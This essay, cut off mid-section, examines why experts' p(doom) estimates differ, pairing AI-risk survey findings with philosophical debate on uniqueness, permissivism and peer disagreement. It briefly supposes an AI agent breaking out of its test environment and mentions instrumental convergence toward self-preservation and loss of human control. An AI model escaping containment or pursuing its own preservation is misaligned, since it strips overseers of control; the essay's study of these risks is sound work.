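# Can reasonable researchers disagree about p(doom)? The uniqueness thesis and permissivism

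## What p(doom) estimates measure and how far they differ

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers, company executives and forecasters have publicly stated figures from near zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites posts from both ends of this range by two researchers who can read the same papers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, put the figure below 1% in 2023, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, put it at 99% in 2024.

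Philosophers have long argued over whether such a gap can be reasonable, mostly without AI in mind. The uniqueness thesis is the claim that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward any proposition. If it is true, and two people with the same evidence hold very different p(doom)s, at least one of them has an unjustified estimate. Permissivism is the opposing view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude. LeCun and Yampolskiy would be a test case only if they were talking about the same event and working from the same evidence, and people who exchange p(doom)s in public often do neither.

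### From evidence to a number

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it exactly as likely as not that AI systems will run a research lab unaided by 2035 has a credence of 0.5 in that proposition. P(doom) is also a credence, though some people prefer to give a range rather than a single number. There are no past cases from which to calculate it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, largely agrees. He put the chance at 10% to 20% in August 2026, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and told CNN that people who estimate such things are "just giving you their gut feeling". This is a useful warning to anyone who takes "10%" for a measured rate, but the numbers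 are still meaningful. Someone with a hunch of 10% has reason to act very differently from someone with a hunch of 90%, and one of those hunches may fit the evidence far better than the other.

Total evidence means everything a person has to go on in judging a proposition. For an engineer at an AI company, that includes published test results, the arguments the engineer has worked through, and whatever goes on inside the company that outsiders never see. A prior is the credence a person has before taking a given piece of evidence into account, such as a researcher's p(doom) on the day before a new model's safety tests come out. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If bad test results are twice as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, the ratio is 2. Bayes' rule connects the three quantities:

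new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are considering the hypothesis that developers will lose control of an advanced AI system by 2040, and they learn that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment. Ana starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks such a breakout is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so her odds become 3 to 9 and her credence rises to 25%. Ben also starts at 10%, but he thinks breakouts like this one are equally probable either way, as ordinary software failures are. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and he stays at 10%. Carla agrees with Ana about the news but starts at 1%, so she ends up near 3%. All three have done the arithmetic correctly. Defenders of uniqueness and permissivists disagree about how far the evidence determines the priors and likelihood ratios, and so about whether all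 three can be rational.

### How wide the spread is

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026, which asked for the probability that AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. The estimates depend on whether AI progress is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, meaning that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The corresponding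 figures are 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030.

The 2% and the 10% are each conditional on a scenario, so a forecaster who wants an overall p(doom) has to weight them by how likely the scenarios are. Suppose two forecasters both accept the panel's figures and, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 90% chance and arrives at 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. The second gives it a 10% chance and arrives at 2.8%. Their totals differ by a factor of more than three, even though they agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

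The figures are also medians, which show the middle of expert opinion but not its spread. The median could be 10% if every panelist answered within a point or two of it, or if a quarter answered below 1% and another quarter above 40%.

The panel's earlier waves give a better idea of the width, on other questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analyzed the first three waves, with 339 experts. On many questions each expert gave a median forecast plus a low and a high one (the 25th and 75th percentiles). The researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, pooled the distributions, and split the variance of the pool in two:

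total variance = average variance within each expert's distribution + variance between the experts' means

Differences between experts' central forecasts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounted for the other 49%. Some of the differences between experts were large. When asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

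Those waves covered topics like capabilities and adoption, so it would be a mistake to apply the 51% to p(doom). I would guess that it understates the disagreement there, but the published figures include no comparable split for catastrophe.

Forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement was between experts in the same profession, which counts against explaining it by professional background.

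### Different events, dates and conditions

Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Two statements from the same week of September 2026 show the difference. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. If people survived under machines they could not overrule, that would fit Christiano's description but not Hubinger's. Someone could therefore consistently think loss of control likely and extinction very unlikely.

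An estimate's time frame can also easily change when someone repeats it. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which cuts ten years to about four. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who expects the most capable systems to arrive late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If the panelists do come to agree, the median expert expects it to happen around 2050. A person with that timeline could hold a tiny p(doom) for the next decade and a substantial one for the century.

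Estimates depend most on the size of the catastrophe in question. In a study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes over five years if nobody acts to reduce them. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The LEAP threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people. Scribner's article about how AI could kill everyone includes a chart from the same research, and a hasty reader could easily mistake its highest figure, 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, for a p(doom). The LEAP experts' answers vary just as much with the size of the catastrophe. Their median was 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 1% to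 5% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same year.

### Different evidence

Two people can estimate the probability of the same event, by the same date and under the same condition, and still have considered different arguments. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the debate as a stack of layers: the arguments that first come to mind, the standard rejoinders, then the rejoinders to those, and so on. By his own account, he was on the bottom layer until recently. He had put off reading about the subject, partly for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring. In January 2025 he talked for three hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, and argued mainly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. Yudkowsky had spent years on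 replies that Gowers had not yet considered, so their disagreement is no evidence for permissivism.

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 AI experts and got 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Most of the AI safety group came from the fellowship program where Field did the research. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, then their agreement with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

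Many respondents to Field's survey did not know the safety literature. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The respondents least familiar with the literature were also the least concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field finds two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and suggests that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

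That reading is plausible, but the survey gives it only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The short readings gave respondents some of the missing arguments but barely changed their opinions, though a few minutes with one excerpt is a weak test. The most concerned respondents also had a knowledge gap, as they knew slightly less about empirical machine learning.

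### Disagreement over what causes what

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyzes conversations about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. It uses several language models to break the speakers' reasoning into four kinds of premise: definitional (what words like "doom" mean), factual (how things are, such as what current systems can do), causal (what leads to what), and moral (what matters). On existential risk, it traces the disagreement mainly to causal premises about design and emergence in complex systems, roughly whether builders determine how such a system behaves or whether behavior appears that nobody designed. It finds little moral disagreement. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample, and the reasons people give in conversation may not be the ones that produced their credence. Still, the result suggests that agreeing on terms and sharing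 facts would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

The LEAP experts' written reasons show this kind of disagreement. In the 2026 catastrophe questions, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they disagreed over whether smaller disasters would scare governments into protective action before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Murphy and colleagues had earlier found two experts who drew opposite conclusions from the years since ChatGPT's release. One denied that those years "would justify expecting rapid progress over the next 5". The other called the progress "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Both had the same public evidence but seem to have assigned it different likelihood ratios.

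Those two experts may also have known different things. A 2023 project came close to a cleaner case by having concerned and skeptical forecasters argue about AI risk at length, and neither side moved much. In a fully clean but hypothetical case, two panelists answer the LEAP question exactly as worded, for 2100 and assuming rapid progress. They have read the same studies and worked through the same objections, and their forecasting records are equally good, but one says 2% and the other says 30%.

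## Whether one body of evidence allows only one rational opinion

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, the epistemologist Feldman describes an undergraduate course he co-taught on rationality, relativism and religion. The students held many religious views, and nearly all respected the views they rejected. They "agreed to disagree" and concluded that reasonable people can disagree about religion. Feldman wanted to know what this could sensibly mean.

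The students had explained their reasons to one another, and they thought the evidence adequately supported both the atheists' belief and the theists'. Some weaker readings of their claim are easy to accept but miss what they meant. A generally reasonable person can occasionally hold an unreasonable belief. A hostage may cope better by believing that release is near, whatever the evidence. Two drivers at an unmarked fork can reasonably take different roads, though neither has grounds to believe that theirs is the right one. People with different evidence can also reasonably differ, as when one of them goes to bed before the late news revises the weather forecast.

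Feldman argues that one body of evidence allows only one rational opinion. In his example, a detective has strong evidence against Lefty and equally strong evidence against Righty, and knows that only one of them could be guilty. The evidence against each man is also evidence that the other is innocent, so she should suspend judgment rather than believe either man guilty. Any colleague with the same evidence should do the same.

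### At most one attitude, and for whom

Feldman concludes from cases like this that the evidence justifies at most one of belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment, which is the uniqueness thesis. Roger White's "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) defends a version on which exactly one attitude is rational. Feldman's version allows for cases in which no attitude is rational, but neither philosopher's argument depends on such cases.

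Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, point to a larger difference, which is that Feldman's thesis concerns what the evidence supports, while White's concerns what people may rationally believe. Someone could hold that the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.7 and still count a person at 0.68 as rational, since nobody can weigh evidence to two decimal places. Titelbaum and Kopec are permissivists about evidential support itself. When the evidence neither entails nor refutes a hypothesis, they think there is often no fact about how strongly it supports the hypothesis until one specifies a person's epistemic standards, meaning the person's ways of getting from evidence to opinion, such as how much weight to give simplicity or precedent.

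White's wording could also mean two things. Intrapersonal uniqueness is the claim that a particular person with particular evidence has only one rational option. Interpersonal uniqueness is the claim that everyone with that evidence has the same single rational option. White later said he meant the interpersonal claim. Many permissivists accept intrapersonal uniqueness but reject interpersonal uniqueness.

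Suppose Dora and Eli have the same evidence, and it is rational for Dora to have a credence of 0.6 in some hypothesis and for Eli to have 0.5. They then learn something with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Eli's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:2, so his credence becomes 0.6, while Dora's rises to about 0.69. White asks why Dora should not stay at 0.6. Eli now has the same evidence as she does and is rational at 0.6, so under permissivism she seems free to ignore the news.

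Titelbaum and Kopec answer for subjective Bayesians, who hold that people can rationally start from different priors. Dora's prior commits her to 0.69 once she hears the news, and 0.6 is right for Eli only because he started from a different prior. White's argument gives Dora a reason to be consistent, but not a reason to agree with Eli. The argument does apply to mild forms of permissivism, since a gap of a tenth is enough to set it up. It also raises a question for permissivists that Titelbaum and Kopec admit is open: if several priors are rational, why should Dora keep the one she had yesterday?

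That question is harder for Jackson (2026), who argues in *The Case for Epistemic Options* that even one person at one time can have several rational options. Jackson imagines an investor looking at a startup with a strong team and rapid growth, but also a crowded market and some suspicious figures. Trusted advisers disagree. Jackson thinks the investor could rationally believe that the company will succeed, believe that it will fail, or withhold belief. Jackson expects such cases wherever the evidence is complex and of very different kinds, as with elections, medical diagnoses and the future of AI. Feldman would presumably say that the investor, like the detective, should suspend judgment. The example will persuade only those who already feel that belief would be rational here. Jackson also needs to explain why the investor should not switch between these opinions from day to day.

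### Credences and the edge of the permissible

Uniqueness is a stronger claim when the attitude is a credence. If the only options are belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment, the evidence plausibly leaves one sensible choice in most cases. But if 0.7 is the rational credence, uniqueness rules out even 0.69. In *Online Papers*, Kelly describes his side of a published debate with White as an argument against the view that evidence always allows only one rational attitude. He finds uniqueness most plausible for the three-way choice. In one of his examples, his credence is 0.7, yours is slightly lower, and each of you admits that the other's is just as reasonable. It is hard to say what mistake either of you has made.

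Replacing single probabilities with ranges does not by itself help permissivists. Dogramaci and Horowitz point out in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016) that a defender of uniqueness can hold that the one rational attitude is itself a range. If that range is 0.5 to 0.7, for example, everyone with the evidence should have that imprecise credence, and nobody may pick a point inside it.

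Permissivism also faces an objection about the limits of the permissible range. Suppose the rational credences run from about 0.5 to about 0.7, but nobody can be sure exactly where the range ends. A credence of 0.7 may then fall just outside it, while 0.6 is safely inside. Schultheis (2018) uses this kind of case to argue that permissivism allows credences that a person should regard as worse than an available alternative. Bradley, in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, calls the objection potentially devastating but thinks permissivists can block it. For Bradley, the issue depends on whether people should be certain that their own credences are rational.

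### Whether evidence can support both sides

Extreme permissivism is the claim that the same evidence can make it rational to believe a proposition and equally rational to believe its negation. Milder forms allow a choice between believing and suspending judgment, or between credences such as 0.5 and 0.7. White and Ernest Sosa have an argument that applies only to the extreme form:

1. It is rational to believe a proposition only if the total evidence supports it.
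2. To whatever extent the evidence supports a proposition, it counts against the negation.
3. So the evidence cannot support both.
4. So it cannot be rational to believe the proposition and also rational to believe its negation.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that the argument relies on there being a single set of standards for judging evidence, by which the same evidence could hardly support both belief and disbelief. On Schoenfield's view, there are several rational sets of epistemic standards. Anna's standards lead from the evidence to belief and Bob's lead from it to disbelief, but no one set leads to both.

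Feldman had already objected that this only raises the same question about the standards themselves. Suppose Lefty embezzled money from the firm and Righty is suspected of an affair. One detective thinks embezzlement is the better sign of guilt, and another thinks the affair is. If they have reasons for these weightings, they can discuss the reasons and find out which weighting is better. If they have none, Feldman sees no ground for allowing them the weightings. Schoenfield accepts that nobody can justify their most basic standards without relying on those standards, but adds that the same is true of someone who believes only one set of standards is rational. This is a fair reply to a demand for proof, since defenders of uniqueness cannot meet the demand either, but it is weaker support for the claim that there are two rational sets.

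Permissivists usually argue from cases. Gideon Rosen points out that paleontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems unlikely that all but one camp are irrational. Defenders of uniqueness can answer that no two people have quite the same evidence. Schoenfield finds this implausible for paleontologists, who get most of their relevant evidence from the same books and papers. If every difference in life history counted, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have evidence about dinosaurs that a paleontologist lacked. This does not quite settle the matter, because years of handling fossils could teach a person things that no paper contains.

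Kelly has suggested another source of rational differences, which goes back to William James. People want to believe truths and to avoid errors, and they may reasonably weigh these aims differently. A simple model makes the idea precise. Let a true belief be worth *R*, let a false one cost *W*, and let suspending judgment be worth nothing. A person whose credence is *p* then expects to gain from believing when

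*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*R* + *W*)

Two people who both have a credence of 0.7 in a claim can differ on whether to believe it without either making a mistake, because they may weigh errors differently. If one counts an error as twice as bad as a truth is good, the threshold for belief is 2/3 and that person should believe the claim. If the other counts an error as four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8 and that person should suspend judgment.

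This is probably the most natural argument for permissivism about belief, but it supports only a limited form of it. Jackson points out that attitudes to risk can explain why one person believes and another withholds judgment, but not why one believes and another disbelieves. In the model, being wrong is at least as bad as being right is good, so the threshold for belief is never below one half, and a credence of 0.7 cannot lead anyone to disbelieve. The two people also share the credence of 0.7, so someone could accept everything in the example and still think that the evidence allows only one credence.

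### Pills and upbringings

White's best-known argument compares weighing evidence with taking a pill. Suppose the evidence makes it rational to believe that a defendant is guilty and equally rational to believe that the defendant is innocent. Then a juror could weigh the evidence impeccably and reach either belief, and something other than the evidence would determine which. White argues that the juror would then be no more likely to reach the truth by weighing the evidence than by swallowing a pill that induces one of the two beliefs at random. But weighing the evidence is obviously better than taking the pill, so White concludes that the supposition is false.

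Like the argument about support for both sides, the pill argument is aimed at the extreme form of permissivism. If the only permissible credences are 0.6 and 0.7, a pill that picks between them can do little harm. But the underlying charge of arbitrariness also applies to milder forms, since one can still ask a person at 0.7 why they are not at 0.6.

Schoenfield replies that the pill looks attractive only from a neutral standpoint, which nobody has. Sally, an atheist who grants that theism is also rational, thinks her own standards are the most likely to lead her to the truth. A pill that changed only her belief might leave her with one that those standards count against, and a pill that changed her standards would replace them with ones she trusts less, so she has reason to refuse either.

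White also imagines choosing between two graduate schools. At MIT he would learn standards that lead from the evidence to one conclusion, and at Berkeley standards that lead to the opposite one. If both sets of standards are rational, he might as well let his preference in weather decide which opinion he ends up with. Titelbaum and Kopec respond that chance also determines what evidence people have. They imagine Miriam, who must choose between a college that will teach her only the facts that favor evolution and one that will teach her only the facts that count against it. Students who know only one of the curricula can respond rationally to what they learn, and nobody concludes that following evidence is pointless. White thinks chance differences in evidence are harmless because most evidence is not misleading. Titelbaum and Kopec see no reason why most rational standards should not be the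 same, since evolution and culture may have weeded out the unreliable ones.

Schoenfield applies the same thinking to people who discover that they are religious because of the community they grew up in. Someone who learns that a teacher may have slipped them a drug that distorts reasoning should worry that their answer is irrational, and should become less confident in it. If the religious case is permissive, the believer doesn't have this worry, because a different upbringing would have led to a different rational belief. The believer might still fear that the belief is false, and might think that, with all religious reasoning set aside, it is not especially likely to be true. But the same is true of a perfectly rational hermit who thinks the question through alone in a cave. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who gives up a belief because of this fear must do the same in every permissive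 case, and so must reject permissivism.

The reasoning is sound, but a reader who finds it obvious that a belief should look likely to be true even when one sets aside one's own reasoning will take the hermit as evidence against permissivism. Schoenfield also assumes without argument that the religious case is permissive. She accepts one odd consequence of the view, which is that a person should refuse a pill that would install new rational standards but need not worry on learning that they took it years ago.

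Brueckner and Bundy (2012), in *On "epistemic permissiveness"*, reconstruct White's arguments against extreme permissivism and conclude that they fail even there.

### The Reasoning Room

Titelbaum and Kopec's fullest answer to the pill objection is a thought experiment. You are in a room with nine other people, and all ten of you have the same evidence about a series of hypotheses, but each of you reasons about it differently. For every hypothesis, nine people reach the correct conclusion and the tenth reaches the opposite one. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, and in the long run each person's reasoning leads to the truth 90% of the time.

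Suppose you are in a room of people evaluating a hypothesis, and your reasoning, which reaches the truth nine times in ten, favors it. Titelbaum and Kopec hold that it is rational to give the hypothesis a credence of 0.9, even if you are certain that someone else in the room has rationally reached the opposite conclusion. Your reasoning is still more reliable than a pill that gives you a belief at random, which would be right only half the time. They compare the room to groups of climate forecasters, who analyze much the same data by different methods and may be about equally reliable in the long run.

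Now you ask one of the other nine, picked at random, and she disagrees. If you are right, only one of the nine would disagree, so the chance of picking her was 1/9. If you are wrong, all nine would disagree. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, and your prior odds were 9 to 1:

new odds = 9 × 1/9 = 1

Her disagreement should lower your credence to 0.5. If she had agreed with you, it should have risen to 1, since nobody ever agrees with the odd one out. So a permissivist can keep an opinion while knowing that rational dissenters exist, and still change it on meeting one. At least in this example, permissivism is compatible with the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion should count as much as your own.

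The reply to White depends on the nine-to-one split. If the ten people split five to five on every hypothesis, their average accuracy would be 50%, the same as the pill's. The example of the room therefore does little to answer White on questions where equally able people regularly split evenly.

Defenders of uniqueness can also deny that the ten people have the same evidence, because each knows how their own reasoning came out and did not start with the others' results. Titelbaum and Kopec object that a person could then create evidence by making a mistake. If the original evidence counts against the hypothesis, misjudging it would make it rational to believe the hypothesis. But each person's verdict is like a reading from a thermometer that is right nine times in ten, and a wrong reading from such a thermometer is still evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec treat another person's verdict as strong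 enough to lower your confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, so it would be odd if your own equally reliable verdict counted for nothing. The room example does not prove that permissive cases exist, but it does show that if they exist, reasoning in them can still be a good way to find the truth.

### Why people call each other irrational

Dogramaci and Horowitz start from the social habit of praising some beliefs as sensible and criticizing others as irrational or stupid. They assume that this habit does some practical good and ask what that good is. It cannot just be consistency, because people also criticize conspiracy theorists whose stories are completely consistent. Reliability alone does not explain it either. Philosophers have long discussed a clairvoyant whose hunches are reliable but who has no reason to trust them, and many people would call those hunches irrational.

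Dogramaci and Horowitz argue that criticism leads people to reason by the same reliable rules, so that they can serve as one another's "epistemic surrogates". If you walk down the hall and report that Bob is in his office, a colleague can rely on your report without investigating your record, because they would have concluded the same thing had they made the trip. For the same reason, people can accept that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem without working through the proof. Dogramaci and Horowitz argue that this requires uniqueness. If rational people could reason by different rules, knowing that someone was rational would not be enough to make their testimony safe to rely on.

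An inference to the best explanation is weaker when there is a good rival explanation, and moderate permissivism offers one. Perhaps rational people reason by similar rules of similar reliability, in which case they would still be right about Bob's office. Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that such people would be less reliable than perfect surrogates. They add that a high standard can be worth promoting even if almost nobody meets it, as with a teacher who rarely gives an A+.

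The strongest permissivist answer is that differences in reasoning are useful too. In the Reasoning Room, a second person's agreement raises your confidence from 0.9 to certainty because the two of you tend to make mistakes on different occasions. If you both applied identical rules flawlessly to identical evidence, her agreement would add nothing. A community of perfect surrogates would be easy to trust but bad at noticing faults in its shared rules. Dogramaci and Horowitz assume that our own rules are reliable, as any non-skeptic must to some extent, but that assumption may make conformity look safer than it is.

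Their argument is a more serious problem for Kelly's suggestion about truth and error. If you would never accept the word of someone who risks more error than you do in pursuit of the truth, it is unclear what you gain by calling that person rational. Schoenfield separates trust from rationality. An atheist may think the neighborhood priest perfectly rational and better informed about the Bible, yet not defer to him on whether Jesus performed miracles, because the two weigh the evidence differently. People do talk about one another this way, but permissivists still need to explain the point of calling someone rational when you wouldn't trust their judgment.

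### What each side still has to explain

Titelbaum and Kopec quote an example from Patrick Suppes that is awkward for both sides. A man has bought grapes at the same store fifteen times, and they have never been rotten. With no other information, he assigns a probability of 2/3 that the next grapes will be rotten. Suppes called this unreasonable but was not prepared to say what the best probability would be.

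Defenders of uniqueness think one way of weighing evidence is best, and they need to explain what makes it best. Schoenfield doubts that general principles of reasoning could ever determine an exact credence in, say, the proposition that there are more than three hundred elephants. Rudolf Carnap tried to find such principles and failed, and choosing a single correct prior remains a problem. Uniqueness also implies that careful people are often irrational. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* applies this to philosophers, who disagree about almost everything despite sharing the same evidence. If uniqueness is true, each must conclude that their own belief is irrational, or that their opponents' beliefs are, or both, though the opponents often seem just as intelligent and hardworking.

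If several other numbers are permissible, permissivists have to explain why 2/3 is not. Titelbaum is willing to accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, in which case the man with the grapes may be unusual but not irrational. Most permissivists want to rule out his opinion, so they need a limit on which opinions are permissible. Dogramaci and Horowitz suspect that the limits of a permitted range would be harder to know than a single permitted value.

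Titelbaum and Kopec think the best motivation for uniqueness may be a tension in permissivism, though they find it difficult to state precisely. Permissivists must respect other people's standards as equally rational while treating their own as authoritative. Sally, for example, must grant that a theist who has read everything she has read made no mistake, and still believe he is wrong.

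## What to do when an equally informed person disagrees

Sally's position becomes harder to defend once she and the theist meet. Whether two opinions can both be rational is a separate question from whether they stay rational after each person learns of the other's. In the Reasoning Room, for example, two people can rationally disagree only until they meet. Someone who accepts uniqueness could instead say that only one of two people who disagree has judged the evidence correctly, and that this person may keep their opinion after hearing from the other.

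### The restaurant bill

An epistemic peer is someone with the same evidence as you and equal ability to judge it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that you and four friends add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one friend gets $45. Over many dinners the two of you have usually agreed, and when you didn't, she was right as often as you were. Tonight neither of you is tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence, as the equal weight view requires.

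A mistake by you would explain the disagreement just as well as a mistake by her. You can't break the tie by insisting that the answer is $43, because that answer is what you disagree about. Christensen therefore asks you to set the disputed reasoning aside when you judge who probably made the mistake. Sometimes you have other grounds for judging. If your friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, you could keep your answer, because she would evidently have skipped a common-sense check that is much more reliable than mental arithmetic.

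Christensen argues that peers who disagree should come close to splitting the difference, though he gives no formula for how far to move. If a colleague were slightly more reliable than you, you should end up slightly nearer to her opinion than to your original one. It would therefore be odd if you barely moved when she was exactly as reliable as you.

Your friend's answer is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well you have judged your evidence. Christensen compares it to a doctor working out a dosage and then learning that someone had given them a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. The doctor should get the dosage checked, even if they are in the unaffected 1% and the dosage is right.

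### Whether the original evidence still counts

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view discards the evidence people started with. Suppose Fay and Hal have the same evidence about a hypothesis, and it supports a credence of 0.2. Fay arrives at 0.2 and Hal at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly grants that Hal's opinion may give Fay some reason to move, but not that she must move as far as he does. After they talk, they still have their original evidence, and they also know that one of them arrived at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. On the equal weight view, only those two facts about their credences affect the result.

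In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in a hypothesis, but two peers misjudge it and hold credences of 0.7 and 0.9. They average these to 0.8. The equal weight view implies that 0.8 is the reasonable credence, although neither peer has a good reason to believe the hypothesis.

That case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks splitting the difference is enough to make an opinion rational. But Kelly's alternative is hard to use as advice, because Hal also thinks the original evidence is on his side and can't tell by introspection that he misjudged it. Christensen accepts that Hal and Fay are not in entirely the same position. If neither changes their view, Hal has made two mistakes, misreading the evidence and ignoring Fay, while Fay has made only one, ignoring Hal.

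The view also has a problem when applied to itself. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that Kelly and Ralph Wedgwood reject it and seem to be peers of the philosophers who accept it. By their own rule, the philosophers who accept it should become less sure of it. This doesn't show that the rule is false, since people can have good reason to doubt something true.

### How much permissivism helps

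Kelly thinks the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. If two people already accept that their slightly different credences are both reasonable, meeting gives neither a reason to change their credence. Kelly believes that such cases exist and that in them the two people may give each other's opinions no weight.

Christensen doubts that people can sustain a "live and let live" attitude, in which they keep their own opinion while granting that the other person's is equally rational. For example, you and a colleague might be doctors with the same patient and the same data. You are 65% confident in theory A because it is simpler, and she is 65% confident in theory B because it fits the data better. If theory A calls for an excruciating treatment, it would be strange to order it while assuring your colleague that the evidence supports her opinion just as well as yours. If her way of weighing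 simplicity against fit is generally as accurate as yours, you have no reason to trust yours more in this case. If hers is less accurate, Christensen asks why you would call it equally rational. A permissivist like Schoenfield can answer that people are entitled to trust their own standards most, but the patient might reasonably want a stronger justification for the treatment.

Even someone who finds the doctors' case unpersuasive has a reason to move when the gap is large. Christensen points out that two opinions may be too far apart for both to fall within the permissible range. If they would have to be at its opposite ends, that is already some evidence that one of them is outside it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that you or a peer has misjudged the evidence, and that a gap as wide as yours is four times as probable if one of you has. The prior odds of a mistake are 1 to 4,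 so

new odds = 1/4 × 4 = 1

The chance that one of you has made a mistake rises to 50%, and you are as likely to have made it as your peer. Under uniqueness, any difference in credence would mean that at least one of you had made a mistake. Permissivism therefore weakens the case for moving toward your peer's credence, especially when your credences are close. It weakens the case less when they are as far apart as 0.1% and 20%.

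### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved a theorem in 1976 that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. If two people start from the same prior, each update by Bayes' rule on their own evidence, and have common knowledge of their resulting credences in some event, then those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* lists common knowledge of each other's rationality as a further condition.

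For example, two engineers both start at even odds that a system is unsafe, and each runs a separate test. One gets a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 0.75. The other gets a ratio of 1.5 and moves to 0.6. When they exchange credences, each can work out how strong the other's result was. If the tests are independent, the odds become 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and both engineers arrive at 0.82. This is higher than either engineer's credence before the exchange, so the theorem doesn't support averaging.

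The theorem has little bearing on disagreements between people who start from different priors, and permissivists think rational people often do. It is more useful to defenders of uniqueness, because if there is only one rational prior, two people whose credences are common knowledge can't disagree and both be rational. In practice, though, it is hard to make anyone's honest credence common knowledge.

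### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people concerned about AI (safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of the field). Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

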